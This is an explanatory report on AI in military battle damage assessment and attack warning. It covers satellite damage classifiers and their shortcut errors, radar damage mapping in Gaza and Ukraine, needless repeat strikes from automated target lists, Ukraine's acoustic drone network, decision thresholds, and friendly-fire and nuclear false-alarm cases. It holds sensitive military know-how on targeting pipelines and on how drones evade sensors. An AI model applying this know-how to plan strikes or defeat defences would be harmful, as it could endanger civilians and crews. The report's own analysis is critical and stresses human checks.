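Change detection software compares images of the same place from different dates and marks what has changed. With optical images, the software first aligns the pair so that each building covers the same pixels in both. A neural network then extracts features from each image, compares them and estimates a damage level. Many programs estimate damage for every pixel and average the results within each building's outline. Shadows, seasons and camera angles also change between images, so the network has to learn from labelled pairs which differences to ignore.

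Much of the software for assessing damage was trained on xBD, a dataset released in 2019. It contains satellite image pairs from 19 natural disasters but none from wars, with about 850,000 building outlines and four damage levels from "no damage" to "destroyed". The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, used it for a public competition called xView2.

The winner of that competition still has the highest overall score of the nine models compared on xBD in *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2026). Its macro-F1 is 0.822, and the lowest of the nine is 0.786. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high, and macro-F1 averages it over the damage levels. Several years of newer designs have brought almost no progress on this measure.

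Guo and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on a building's surroundings instead of the building itself. In a disaster most damaged buildings have damaged neighbours, so a model that does this will usually be right. To test seven of the models, they cut buildings out of the images and pasted them, with their pixels unchanged, into different neighbourhoods. They left out floods, where the water around a building is part of the definition of damage. The models classified 73 to 87 per cent of intact buildings moved into heavily damaged areas as damaged, and recognised the damage in only 11 to 23 per cent of damaged buildings moved among intact ones. They also assigned damage to most of the places where the researchers had removed the building.

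The test used artificial images, but the models also did badly on real buildings that differed from their neighbours. All nine missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among mostly intact ones. Such buildings are too rare in xBD to affect the overall score much, but they matter for military use because a precise strike often leaves one damaged building in an intact street.

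The surroundings explain only some of the errors. A model given almost nothing but the building itself still missed 38 to 46 per cent of isolated destroyed buildings. Such buildings are rare in the training data and may also look different, for instance because there is less debris around them. Guo and colleagues built an addition that makes existing models rely more on the building, but it removed only 8 to 18 per cent of the errors on buildings that differed from their neighbours.

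Armed forces may have better software, trained on their own strikes, but they have not published comparable scores. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) reports that in civilian disaster response, human experts still produce most rapid damage maps by eye. The review also finds that software still performs poorly on regions and events absent from its training data.

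### Radar results from Gaza and Ukraine

Optical satellites need daylight and a clear sky. Radar satellites send out their own microwave pulses, so they work at night and through cloud.

One radar method uses coherence, a measure from 0 to 1 of how similar the echoes from a patch of ground are on two satellite passes. A concrete building reflects radar pulses almost the same way each time. If a wall shifts or a floor collapses, the echo changes and coherence drops. The software calculates each patch's normal range of coherence from images taken before the war, then flags patches whose coherence falls well below that range.

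*Deep Learning-based Damage Mapping with InSAR Coherence Time Series* (2021) explains that rain, snow, farm work and cars moving in a car park also lower coherence, so a drop does not always mean damage. The calculation averages over neighbouring pixels, which makes the map coarser than the original image.

In *Active InSAR monitoring of building damage in Gaza during the Israel-Hamas War*, Scher and Van Den Hoek (2025) used coherence to track damage in Gaza about once a week during the first year of the war. They analysed 321 free images from the European Sentinel-1 satellites and estimated that 191,263 buildings, or 58 per cent of the total, had been damaged or destroyed. Their method applies a statistical rule and needs no labelled examples of damage. The rate of new damage it detected fell by 78 per cent during the six-day truce in November 2023, a good sign that its detections reflected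 the level of fighting.

In *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine*, Dietrich, Peters and colleagues (2024) used the same satellites but only the strength of the echo. They trained a model on damage that analysts at the United Nations Satellite Centre (UNOSAT) had marked by eye on detailed optical images, and tested it on places that were not in the training data. Both studies treated UNOSAT's labels as the correct answers and used images from before the war to check for false alarms.

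| Study and setting | Share of damage found | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Van Den Hoek, parts of Gaza suited to the method | 86.2% | 1.2% |
| Scher and Van Den Hoek, all of Gaza | 74.8% | 1.1% |
| Dietrich and colleagues, unseen places in Ukraine, lower threshold | 84.6% | 22.0% |
| Dietrich and colleagues, unseen places in Ukraine, higher threshold | 46.5% | 2.7% |

The abstract of the Gaza study gives the share of damage found as 92.5 per cent. In the results section, however, that figure is the overall agreement with UNOSAT, a measure that also counts undamaged places the method correctly left unflagged. The lower figure for all of Gaza includes sparsely built areas, where echoes vary too much even in peacetime.

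At the higher threshold, 90 per cent of the Ukrainian model's flags were correct in the test. That figure does not apply to the whole country, because about a third of the test cases were damaged and damage is much rarer nationally. Dietrich and colleagues estimate that 2.7 per cent of Ukraine's buildings were probably damaged in the first two years. If 270 of 10,000 buildings are damaged, a model with the same error rates as in the test would flag 126 of them correctly and 263 undamaged buildings wrongly, so only about a third of its flags would be correct. The national map may be more accurate than this, because it combines pixels into buildings and broadly follows the front lines.

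UNOSAT's labels are also imperfect, because its analysts view buildings from above and can miss collapsed walls or lower floors. Scher and Van Den Hoek cite a check after one earthquake in which this kind of assessment missed 26.8 per cent of the damage. Some of the buildings that radar flags and UNOSAT does not may therefore be damaged.

The Gaza map uses squares 40 metres wide, which are small enough to track destruction across a city but too large to show which of two adjoining houses has fallen. Dietrich and colleagues present their tool as a way to decide where analysts should look more closely, not as a replacement for them. Barthelme, Scher and colleagues (2026), in *InSAR+*, describe work that adds optical images and weather data to radar, but they have yet to report results. *Changes in Gaza* (2025) introduces a set of labelled images that covers new construction as well as damage.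 A commander would want both, because the enemy also rebuilds during a long war.

### Repeat strikes that nobody needed

Even a fairly accurate classifier can lead to many unnecessary strikes. In a hypothetical case, a force has struck 100 buildings and destroyed 80. The software correctly classifies 85 per cent of the destroyed buildings and 85 per cent of those still standing.

| | Called destroyed | Called not destroyed |
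|---|---|---|
| 80 destroyed buildings | 68 | 12 |
| 20 buildings still standing | 3 | 17 |
| Total | 71 | 29 |

If the force strikes all 29 buildings that the software labels "not destroyed", 12 of the repeat strikes (41 per cent) will be needless because those buildings are already in ruins. The force will also not strike 3 buildings that are still standing.

The share of repeat strikes that are needless rises as the first strikes destroy more buildings, because fewer standing buildings are left to find. If the force had destroyed 90 of the 100 buildings, about 61 per cent of the repeat strikes would be needless. The share also rises if the software recognises fewer of the destroyed buildings. The models that Guo and colleagues tested detected roughly 60 per cent of isolated damage of all degrees. If the software in the example recognised only 60 per cent of the destroyed buildings, 32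 of 49 repeat strikes would hit buildings already destroyed.

A needless repeat strike wastes a munition and endangers a crew. It can also kill people who weren't there the first time, such as rescuers or residents searching the rubble.

An analyst can prevent most of this by looking at the 29 buildings before anyone nominates them again, which takes about five hours at ten minutes each. The other 3 errors are harder to find because they are among the 71 buildings nobody plans to recheck. Checking a random sample of those would at least show how common such errors are.

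Repeating the assessment with the same software may not correct an error. If the software wrongly judged a building intact because the roof stayed in place over collapsed floors, it will probably make the same mistake after the next strike, and the ruin could stay on the target list.

### What an overhead image leaves out

A correct assessment of physical damage can still mislead if the target was misidentified. A destroyed decoy looks much like a destroyed launcher, and damage assessment software usually takes the target's label from the earlier record. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 288 vehicles as launchers, but 198 were not. If a force destroyed all 288 and the software assessed the damage correctly, the staff could report 288 launchers destroyed when the enemy had lost 90.

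The enemy may also have moved the equipment out before the strike, so an image of a collapsed hangar is weak evidence that the aircraft kept there were destroyed. An image of a buried facility may show only where the bombs went in.

People killed inside a building do not appear in the image either. Change detection software could have correctly reported severe damage to the school in Minab. Because the database listed the building as military, the strike could then have counted as a success. A military that wants to know whom it killed needs other sources, such as hospital records, local news and relatives' accounts.

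Damage assessment can also repeat the mistake that led to the strike. If the target folder records no civilian use of a building, analysts have little reason to look for civilian deaths afterwards. A damage report that lists no civilian deaths is therefore weak evidence that there were none, unless somebody looked for them. Assessment can still help expose a mistake, as its early stages did at Minab.

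### The dispute over Iran's nuclear sites

The argument over the US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites on 22 June 2025 showed that the three questions can have very different answers. Few people disputed the damage at the surface. US aircraft had dropped a dozen of their heaviest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant deep inside a mountain, and satellite images showed the holes.

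The images could not show whether the bombs had wrecked the centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In a preliminary assessment that CNN reported two days after the strikes, the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that the bombing had set Iran's programme back by only a few months. One of CNN's sources said the centrifuges were largely intact. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the centrifuges at Fordow were no longer working. He reasoned that they were too sensitive to survive the vibration from bombs of that size.

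Estimates of the effect on the whole programme also varied. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said they had destroyed several key facilities, which Iran would need years to rebuild. In early July the Pentagon's spokesman put the delay at one to two years, while Grossi thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Some of these statements are compatible, because Iran might need years to rebuild Fordow but only months to get a few centrifuges running somewhere else.

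Iran had more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium before the strikes, and much depended on whether Iran had moved it. Commercial satellite images showed lorries lined up outside Fordow a few days beforehand. The administration denied that Iran had moved the uranium, and the images did not show what the lorries carried. International inspectors had no access to the bombed sites in the following months.

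Better change detection would have resolved very little of this, because the missing evidence was underground or in Iranian hands. The officials who spoke in public also had political reasons to describe the strikes as a success, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had marked its assessment as preliminary and low-confidence. Software that reports functional damage should do the same when its evidence is this limited.

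### The 2026 war and the next target list

In the war that began in February 2026, the US military used AI for battle damage assessment "at speeds not previously possible", according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder. RUSI lists post-strike assessment among the tasks that AI tools in Maven can support. Neither source gives an error rate. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war.

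For months, outsiders had little chance to check the damage in Iran because the satellite company Planet Labs had restricted its images of the country at the US government's request. It restored access to images of nearly 800 sites only in the summer. Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) calls the new images one of the clearest assessments yet of the damage to Iran's military infrastructure. They confirm extensive damage to ammunition depots, missile sites and hangars, and show sunken ships, according to LB.ua's *BBC* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the BBC's analysis. In early July, similar restrictions still applied to images of Gaza, Israel, Lebanon and Iraq.

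The images support the claim that US and Israeli forces did a great deal of physical damage. They do not show how often the military's software classified a building correctly, because nobody has published its results for comparison.

Official totals are an even weaker guide to what Iran can still do. Klare reports that the White House count of 13,000 targets included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. This is the number of targets US forces struck, and they may not have put all of them out of action. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz almost nine months into the war.

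Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Iran's continued attacks do not prove that the damage assessments were wrong, because Iran may have had more weapons than US intelligence thought, or replaced what it lost. But a commander who saw only the number of destroyed targets would have had a poor idea of how the war was going.

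The greatest risk arises when damage assessments feed directly into new target lists, which Klare says can happen in Maven. This helps a force strike a surviving missile battery before it moves, but a site wrongly assessed as "not destroyed" can also be nominated as a target again without anyone deciding that it needs another strike.

After three weeks, US forces were striking 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures cited by Newsmax. At the rates in the example above, software assessing 400 buildings a day would propose 116 for another strike, including 48 already in ruins. RUSI notes that the degree of human oversight over the AI tools in Iran is unclear, so the public does not know how closely anyone reviews such proposals.

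A site that forces have already attacked has been through vetting, legal review and approval, so a busy officer may see no reason to repeat these steps before a second strike. But the original record may be wrong, as it was at Minab, or families may have taken shelter in the building since the first one. A proposal to strike again needs a recent image and its own check for civilians.

Software also needs a way to report that damage is uncertain. Some civilian damage maps have a "possibly damaged" category, which Cioppa and colleagues argue reflects the analyst's uncertainty rather than a physical state. They mention a proposal to count such buildings as intact. That is cautious in disaster research, but a system that automatically lists undamaged targets for another strike would then include every doubtful building.

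## Warning of incoming attack

Threat warning means detecting and classifying a possible attack and alerting forces or civilians in time to act. Because the attacker sets the deadline, operators often have to decide within minutes, before better evidence arrives. Staff who plan a strike or assess its damage can usually take more time if they need it.

### From sensor to siren

A warning system senses, tracks and classifies an approaching object, and people then receive an alert and act on it. For example, when a drone flies towards a town, a radar receives an echo from it or a microphone picks up its engine. Tracking software predicts where the drone should be a few seconds later, and if a new detection appears close to that point, the software links it to the earlier one. After several detections, the software has a track, which is a running estimate of the object's position, speed and heading.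 When two aircraft pass close to each other, the software may attach one aircraft's detections to the other's track.

The next step is to identify the object. Its speed, height and engine noise help, as does identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radio signal prompts an aircraft's transponder to reply with a code. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may have failed or the sender of the signal may have the wrong codes.

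Some attack warnings need no machine learning. Once a rocket's motor burns out, gravity and air resistance determine most of its path, so a computer can calculate roughly where it will land. Israel uses such predictions to sound sirens only in the districts at risk, and its Iron Dome batteries do not fire at rockets heading for open ground. During the June 2025 war with Iran, Israel also sent phone alerts several minutes before the sirens, since a ballistic missile from Iran takes more than ten minutes to arrive.

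Machine learning can help more against drones, which can turn, fly low and resemble harmless objects. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, by Johnson, Green and colleagues, divides a naval engagement into 28 functions, from first detection to final assessment, and scores how well eight AI methods might suit each one. The scores are the team's subjective judgements, so they suggest where the Navy might try AI but don't show that it works there. The paper also notes that functions with a higher decision risk often need a person.

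### Ukraine's network of microphones

Radar often misses drones that fly very low. Modris Kairiss, head of a Latvian centre for autonomous systems, explains in Adevărul's *Lecția ucraineană pentru apărarea împotriva dronelor. Ce lipsește statelor NATO* that traditional air defences were designed for high, fast aircraft and missiles. Radars also emit signals that an enemy can use to locate them, and Russia destroyed many Ukrainian radars in 2022.

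Ukraine responded by using networks of microphones to detect incoming drones and missiles. The largest, Sky Fortress, had almost 10,000 sensors in July 2024, according to Defense One's *Ukraine’s cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (2024). *Sky Fortress*, published by the Ukrainian state-linked outlet UNITED24 Media, later put the number at 14,000, at $400 to $1,000 each, with 15,000 newer sensors to follow. Developers trained the software on large sets of recordings to recognise cruise missiles and the lawnmower-like hum of Shahed drones, the long-range attack drones that Iran designed and Russia now builds. The network combines the sound data with radar data and sends the result to the tablets of gun crews, who drive pickup trucks into firing position.

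A single microphone can detect a nearby drone but can't locate it exactly. The developers of Zvook, a smaller Ukrainian network, planned a four-microphone unit that would find the direction of a sound to within about 5 degrees, according to Militarnyi's *NATO Shows Interest in Ukrainian Acoustic Detection Networks for Air Defense*. At 5 kilometres, a 5-degree error shifts the drone's estimated position more than 400 metres to one side, so the software needs bearings from several sites. Sound also takes about 15 seconds to travel 5 kilometres, during which a drone flying at 400 kilometres an hour covers another 1.6 kilometres.

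Combining sensors also reduces false alarms, which a network of this size would otherwise produce in large numbers. If each of 14,000 sensors classified one sound clip every ten seconds through a ten-hour night, the network would classify about 50 million clips. An error rate of one in 100,000 would then produce about 500 false detections a night. The software can discard most of these by requiring detections to form a plausible track, since a motorcycle, for example, rarely passes one sensor after another in a straight line at 180 kilometres an hour.

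The published results are encouraging but incomplete. UNITED24 Media credits Sky Fortress with helping Ukrainian forces to shoot down 80 of 84 drones in one attack, and reports that 20 per cent of the targets entering Ukrainian airspace are tracked only through acoustic data. Riki Ellison, the founder of an American group that promotes missile defence, told The Economist that the network detects most Russian attack drones. Both claims could be true, because radar may detect many of the same drones. None of these accounts gives a false-alarm rate, and the 80 interceptions also depended on guns, crews and other sensors.

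The low price of Ukraine's Sky Fortress acoustic sensor system is easier to confirm. A senior NATO official said that Ukraine covers its whole territory up to 1,000 metres for less than 50 million euros, according to Euromaidan Press' *“It’s crazy!” NATO marvels at Ukraine’s cheap acoustic sensor system*. Lithuania has deployed the system after repeated incursions by Russian drones, according to Cazalet's *A closer look at Lithuania’s Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system* (2026). Lithuania's pilot version detects drones by sound or by their radio signals, according to Militarnyi's *Lithuania Deploys Ukrainian SkyFortress Acoustic Drone Detection System* (2026).

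### When the drones change

UNITED24 Media reports, without giving a source for the figure, that the system's accuracy fell by only 3 per cent when Russia altered the sound of its drones. Russia has since made a bigger change, from piston engines to jets. According to The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026), Ukraine's interception rate against piston-engined drones peaked at around 95 per cent, but Russia used five times as many jet-powered drones in July 2026 as in June. Figures in UA.News' *Jet-powered drones traveling at 400 km/h* (2026) imply that jets made up about 42 per cent of the Shahed-type drones that Ukraine shot down in September.

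Jet-powered drones sound different from piston-engined ones, so the classifier needs new recordings to recognise them. Even if it does recognise them, their higher speed shortens the warning. If a sensor hears a piston-engined drone 50 kilometres from a town, the drone arrives about 16 minutes later. A jet-powered drone flying at 400 kilometres an hour covers the same distance in seven and a half minutes. If the crew needs five minutes to reach a firing position, its spare time falls from about 11 minutes to two and a half.

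Russian jet drones may also go silent on their final approach, according to an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, reported in *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past some sensors* (Vivdych, 2026). A defence technology adviser to Ukraine's president denied a rumour that the drones carry an extra electric motor for this purpose. An engine that goes quiet near the target would be less of a problem for a network that had already tracked the drone for 100 kilometres than for a single base that relied on its own microphones.

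Other sensors have different blind spots. UNIAN's *ВСУ тестируют уникальную систему обнаружения дронов* describes antennas from Pai Defence, a British-Ukrainian start-up, that pick up drones' radio signals. AI analyses the accumulated data to estimate flight routes and likely launch sites. The company claims a range of up to 48 kilometres for small drones and nearly 160 kilometres for larger fixed-wing ones. The antennas cannot detect drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, and so far only one Ukrainian unit uses them. Combining several types of sensor therefore makes sense, but somebody has to keep checking what the combination misses. NATO JALLC's *UAS acoustic sensor systems for artillery and drone threat detection* (2026), a paper from the alliance's lessons-learned centre, recommends frequent live-fire and simulated exercises that test the sensors and their operators together.

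### How likely an attack must be before anyone acts

However good the sensors are, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. The answer depends on the cost of each possible mistake.

Let *p* be the probability that an attack is real, C(false) the cost of acting when there is no attack, and C(miss) the cost of failing to act when there is one. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × C(false), because acting is a mistake only if there is no attack. The expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × C(miss). Acting is the better choice when

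*p* × C(miss) > (1 − *p*) × C(false),

which rearranges to

*p* > C(false) / (C(false) + C(miss)).

The costs in the table are invented, but they show how far apart two thresholds can be.

| Action | Cost of acting without an attack | Cost of failing to act | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound a siren | 1 (a night's sleep) | 50 | 2% |
| Fire at a possible attacker | 100 (a friendly aircraft shot down) | 50 | 67% |

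Sensor output that justifies a warning may not justify firing. If the evidence suggests a 30 per cent chance of attack, for example, the siren should sound but the missile crew should hold fire. While civilians take shelter, the crew can try to make radio contact, check with another radar station or send a fighter to look.

The formula assumes that the action fully prevents the harm. If sheltering would prevent only half of it, the avoidable loss is 25 instead of 50, and the siren threshold rises to about 4 per cent. The formula also treats the values it compares as known, but how many nights of interrupted sleep a town should accept to avoid one strike without warning is a political choice.

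The formula also needs a real probability, which a classifier's confidence score may not be. If developers train a classifier on equal numbers of drone and harmless sounds, its scores will tend to be accurate only where half of all sounds come from drones. In service, perhaps one sound in 1,000 does. At that rate, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 0.9 per cent, which is too low even for the siren. Engineers can correct for this if they know the true base rate, but that rate varies from night to night.

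### The drone that nobody detected

Ending an alert also requires a threshold. On 1 March 2026, the second day of the Iran war, an Iranian drone hit a US command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, killing six soldiers and wounding more than 30. According to an AP account of the Army's review, published in The Straits Times as *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), the soldiers had sheltered in bunkers since 7 a.m. At about 9.38 a loudspeaker announced an all clear, and they took off their helmets and other protective gear. The drone came through the roof about 20 minutes later. No alarm sounded, because neither the radar nor any other defensive system had detected it.

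The absence of a sensor alert is reassuring only if the sensors would probably have detected a drone. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that one is on its way, and the threshold for an all clear is 2 per cent. If the sensors detect 95 per cent of such drones, the absence of an alert lowers the chance to about 0.6 per cent, and an all clear is reasonable. If they detect only 20 per cent, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent, and everyone should stay in the bunkers.

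Sources disagree about how well the port was defended. The Army says that all US bases in Kuwait had "layered" defences against missiles and drones. One soldier told its investigators that he knew of no air defence at the port. AP had earlier reported that the only US protection came from a Patriot battery near another base, which was poorly suited to shooting down drones. *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (Anews, 2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, cites a person familiar with the findings who said the drone was jet-powered and dived vertically onto the building. Survivors heard it only seconds before impact.

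Military briefers told the families that the drone used new technology that was "undetectable" at the time. The published evidence shows only that the port's sensors missed the drone, which could also have happened because the port had too few sensors of the right kind. If commanders knew that these sensors were weak against drones, the lack of a detection was a poor reason to declare an all clear.

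### The USS Vincennes

People can also misinterpret data from a working sensor. On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced combat system, which combined radar tracking with computer displays.

The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. An operator reported a transponder code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, although the airliner was transmitting a civilian one. Navy investigators thought his equipment had probably picked up a military aircraft still on the ground. Another sailor checked the list of scheduled flights but missed this one. As the aircraft came closer, crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and speeding up, but the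 recorded data showed that it was climbing steadily. The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress had led the crew to fit the data to the attack they expected. Once someone had called the aircraft an F-14, each new report seemed to confirm it. By the formula, the captain may have set a sensible threshold for firing and still made a terrible decision, because the information he received made an attack seem more likely than it was.

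The system's design also contributed to the mistake, since accurate data can still be presented in a way that tired or frightened people are likely to misread. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so someone had to compare successive numbers on a smaller display to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The system had also changed the airliner's track number, and the old number later went to another aircraft. Some analysts suspect that the crew reported a descent because they had asked about the old number.

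### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 Iraq war, the Patriot air-defence system's software twice mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. Patriot classifies the objects it tracks by how they fly. On 23 March, a British Tornado bomber was descending towards its base in Kuwait. Whitcomb (2025), in *Press trivializes downing of U.S. Navy fighter jet with 'friendly fire' label*, writes that its IFF had failed and that the pilot had not yet made radio contact with traffic controllers. The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew fired in what they thought was self-defence, killing both airmen. Ten days later, a Patriot system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

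New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) summarises the later inquiries, which found failures on all sides. The Tornado's transponder had not identified it as friendly, and the Patriot crew lacked adequate training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the mistake. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, added that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. It also noted that because the batteries had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, even a very rare error could kill someone.

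Suppose that 10,000 friendly aircraft and 10 enemy missiles come within range, and that the software recognises every missile but mistakes one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. It will report 20 missiles, of which 10 are friendly aircraft. With the figures in the table, a crew should fire only if the probability that the target is a missile is above 67 per cent, but only half of these reports are correct. A crew would therefore be wrong to fire at every reported missile, even though the software classifies 99.9 per cent of the aircraft correctly.

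An independent check that identified nine of the ten misclassified aircraft as friendly would make the reports right 91 per cent of the time, often enough to fire. IFF is meant to provide this check, and the low overall error rate depends on it. When IFF fails on one aircraft, as it did on the Tornado, that aircraft loses this protection, and the crew cannot tell from the screen.

A crew that believes a missile is homing in on its own radar also has a strong reason to lower its threshold for firing. If the expected loss from failing to fire rises from 50 to 400, the threshold falls from 67 to 20 per cent. The software's label therefore raised both the apparent probability of an attack and the loss the crew expected from waiting.

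Aircraft equipment can make the opposite mistake and identify a friendly missile battery as an enemy one. In late March 2003, a Patriot battery's classifier misidentified a flight of American F-16s, and the battery accidentally targeted them. At the same time, according to Whitcomb, a former Air Force pilot, the F-16s' equipment classified the Patriot's radar signal as an enemy missile site. The flight leader fired, damaging the radar but not injuring the crew.

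Better displays and a second person checking altitude might have helped on the Vincennes, where the correct data were available. A Patriot crew that read its display perfectly would still have seen "missile", so it needed information from outside the classifier and enough time and authority to act on it. General experiments on how readily people accept a machine's output are relevant here, but they rarely reproduce the fear of being hit first.

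### Kuwait, March 2026

On 2 March 2026, the morning after the Port Shuaiba attack, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected and survived. In its statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot down the jets during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

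Many people assumed that a Patriot was responsible. New Lines Magazine still called this the general view on 5 March and asked whether software had contributed. By then, other reports suggested that a fighter was responsible. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and no longer considered a ground-launched missile the leading theory. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival suggested small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) also attributed the incident to a Kuwaiti fighter jet.

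None of these sources has evidence that AI or an automatic firing mode caused the shootdown. If a pilot fired from close behind, a human identification error is the more likely explanation, although a ground controller or a computer display may have identified the jets to the pilot as hostile. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that both types of aircraft carry IFF, so the main open question is why it did not prevent the shots. It isn't clear whether the American jets had their IFF switched on. The military has apparently not published the result of its investigation.

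The day before the shootdown, a drone killed six people in Kuwait without any warning. An official told reporters that several Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace shortly before the shootdown. After an attack that came without warning, another seems more likely and more dangerous to overlook, so people tend to fire on weaker evidence. This is a plausible reason for the mistake, but it has not been established.

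Experienced forces also make such errors. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was preparing to land on its carrier. Early claims about new incidents deserve caution. When a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, Iran's military command attributed it to another American jet, according to The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 281*. US Central Command said the cause was under investigation. One Iranian outlet credited Iran's air defences, then withdrew the claim.

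### Nuclear warning

Nuclear warning follows the same sequence. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars pick up the missiles later in flight. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine can take much less. The base rate of attacks is also far lower than in Ukraine, since no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack.

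Suppose a warning system never misses an attack, and that on any given day the chance of an attack is one in a million and the chance of a false alarm is one in 10,000. Over a million days, the system would raise about one true alarm and 100 false ones. An alarm would be only about 1 per cent likely to be real, even though false alarms would occur only once every 27 years on average.

If leaders in a crisis think the chance of an attack that day is one in 1,000, the probability that the same alarm is real rises to about 91 per cent, even though the sensors have not changed. If the leaders have overestimated the danger, they will also trust the alarm far too much.

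An alarm is far more likely to be real if a second, independent sensor confirms it. If a satellite and a radar each give a false alarm on one day in 10,000, both will do so on the same day only once in 100 million days. In peacetime, an alarm from both is then about 99 per cent likely to be real. These figures hold only if the sensors' errors are independent.

The best-known false alarms had different causes. On 9 November 1979, data from a training scenario entered the live computers of the US warning system, which displayed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip inserted false numbers of incoming missiles into warning messages. Bomber crews started their engines, but the displays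 at different command posts did not match, and the sensors again showed no missiles.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported one American missile launch and then four more after sunlight reflected off high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alert as a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Ground radars had not confirmed an attack, but it was still too early for them to detect one. Petrov later admitted that he had not been certain.

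All three alarms ended safely because people considered more than the warning system's output. In 1979 and 1980 they could check sensors that the fault had not affected. In 1983 Petrov relied mostly on his own judgement of how an attack would begin, which is a form of base-rate reasoning. Because all three alarms ended well, they can't show how often people would reject a false alarm. An officer who expected war might have decided differently from Petrov.

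Supporters of AI in nuclear warning hope it will detect launches earlier and leave more time to decide. Two extra minutes are valuable if officers use them to check another sensor. Software could notice a faint launch that an analyst would overlook, track a missile that changes course, and combine readings from more satellites than people could monitor. The need for this is growing because the United States is adding large numbers of small satellites in low orbits to its few large ones in high orbits. In 2025 it also announced Golden Dome, a plan for a national missile shield that would depend on such tracking.

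No recordings of a real nuclear attack exist for software to learn from, so developers have to use test launches and simulations. These would probably not have included the causes of some past false alarms, such as a misplaced training scenario, a bad chip or a reflection off clouds. Testing is also slow. To be 95 per cent confident that a system gives a false alarm on no more than one day in 10,000, testers would have to run it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. Every substantial software update would restart the count. Testers can replay old data much faster, but only for conditions that have already been recorded.

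AI can also remove the independence that makes two sensors useful. If one model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a flaw in that model can make them appear to agree when they don't. It would be safer to process the two separately and let officers see the original readings. The time gained from faster warnings may also disappear if leaders respond by expecting faster decisions. Several nuclear powers have said that people must keep control of the decision to launch, but that does not settle how far software may influence what those people believe.

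The formula gives different thresholds here too. Putting crews on alert is reversible, so a 1 per cent chance of attack might justify it, provided that an adversary would not see it as preparation for a strike. Launching missiles in response to a false alarm would start the war that the warning system exists to prevent. A state whose submarines would survive a first strike also loses less by waiting, because it can still retaliate after the first explosion. The threshold for launching on warning alone is therefore so close to certainty that it is hard to see how any sensor or model could provide enough evidence to meet it.

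### False alarms and the people who hear them

A low siren threshold leads to many false alarms even when nobody has made a mistake. When the probability of an attack is exactly 2 per cent, 49 of every 50 alarms are false. This rate is acceptable under the formula because one missed attack is considered as harmful as 50 false alarms. But the formula treats each alarm as a separate event and doesn't account for people remembering the previous one.

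Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alarms after many false ones. Suppose a strike would kill ten people if nobody sheltered, and nobody who shelters dies. If 90 per cent of people respond to the siren, about one person dies. If repeated false alarms reduce that to 60 per cent, about four die, even though the sensors and the siren work as well as before. A false alarm therefore also does harm by making later alarms less protective. If this raises C(false) from 1 to 3, the siren threshold rises from 2 to nearly 6 per cent.

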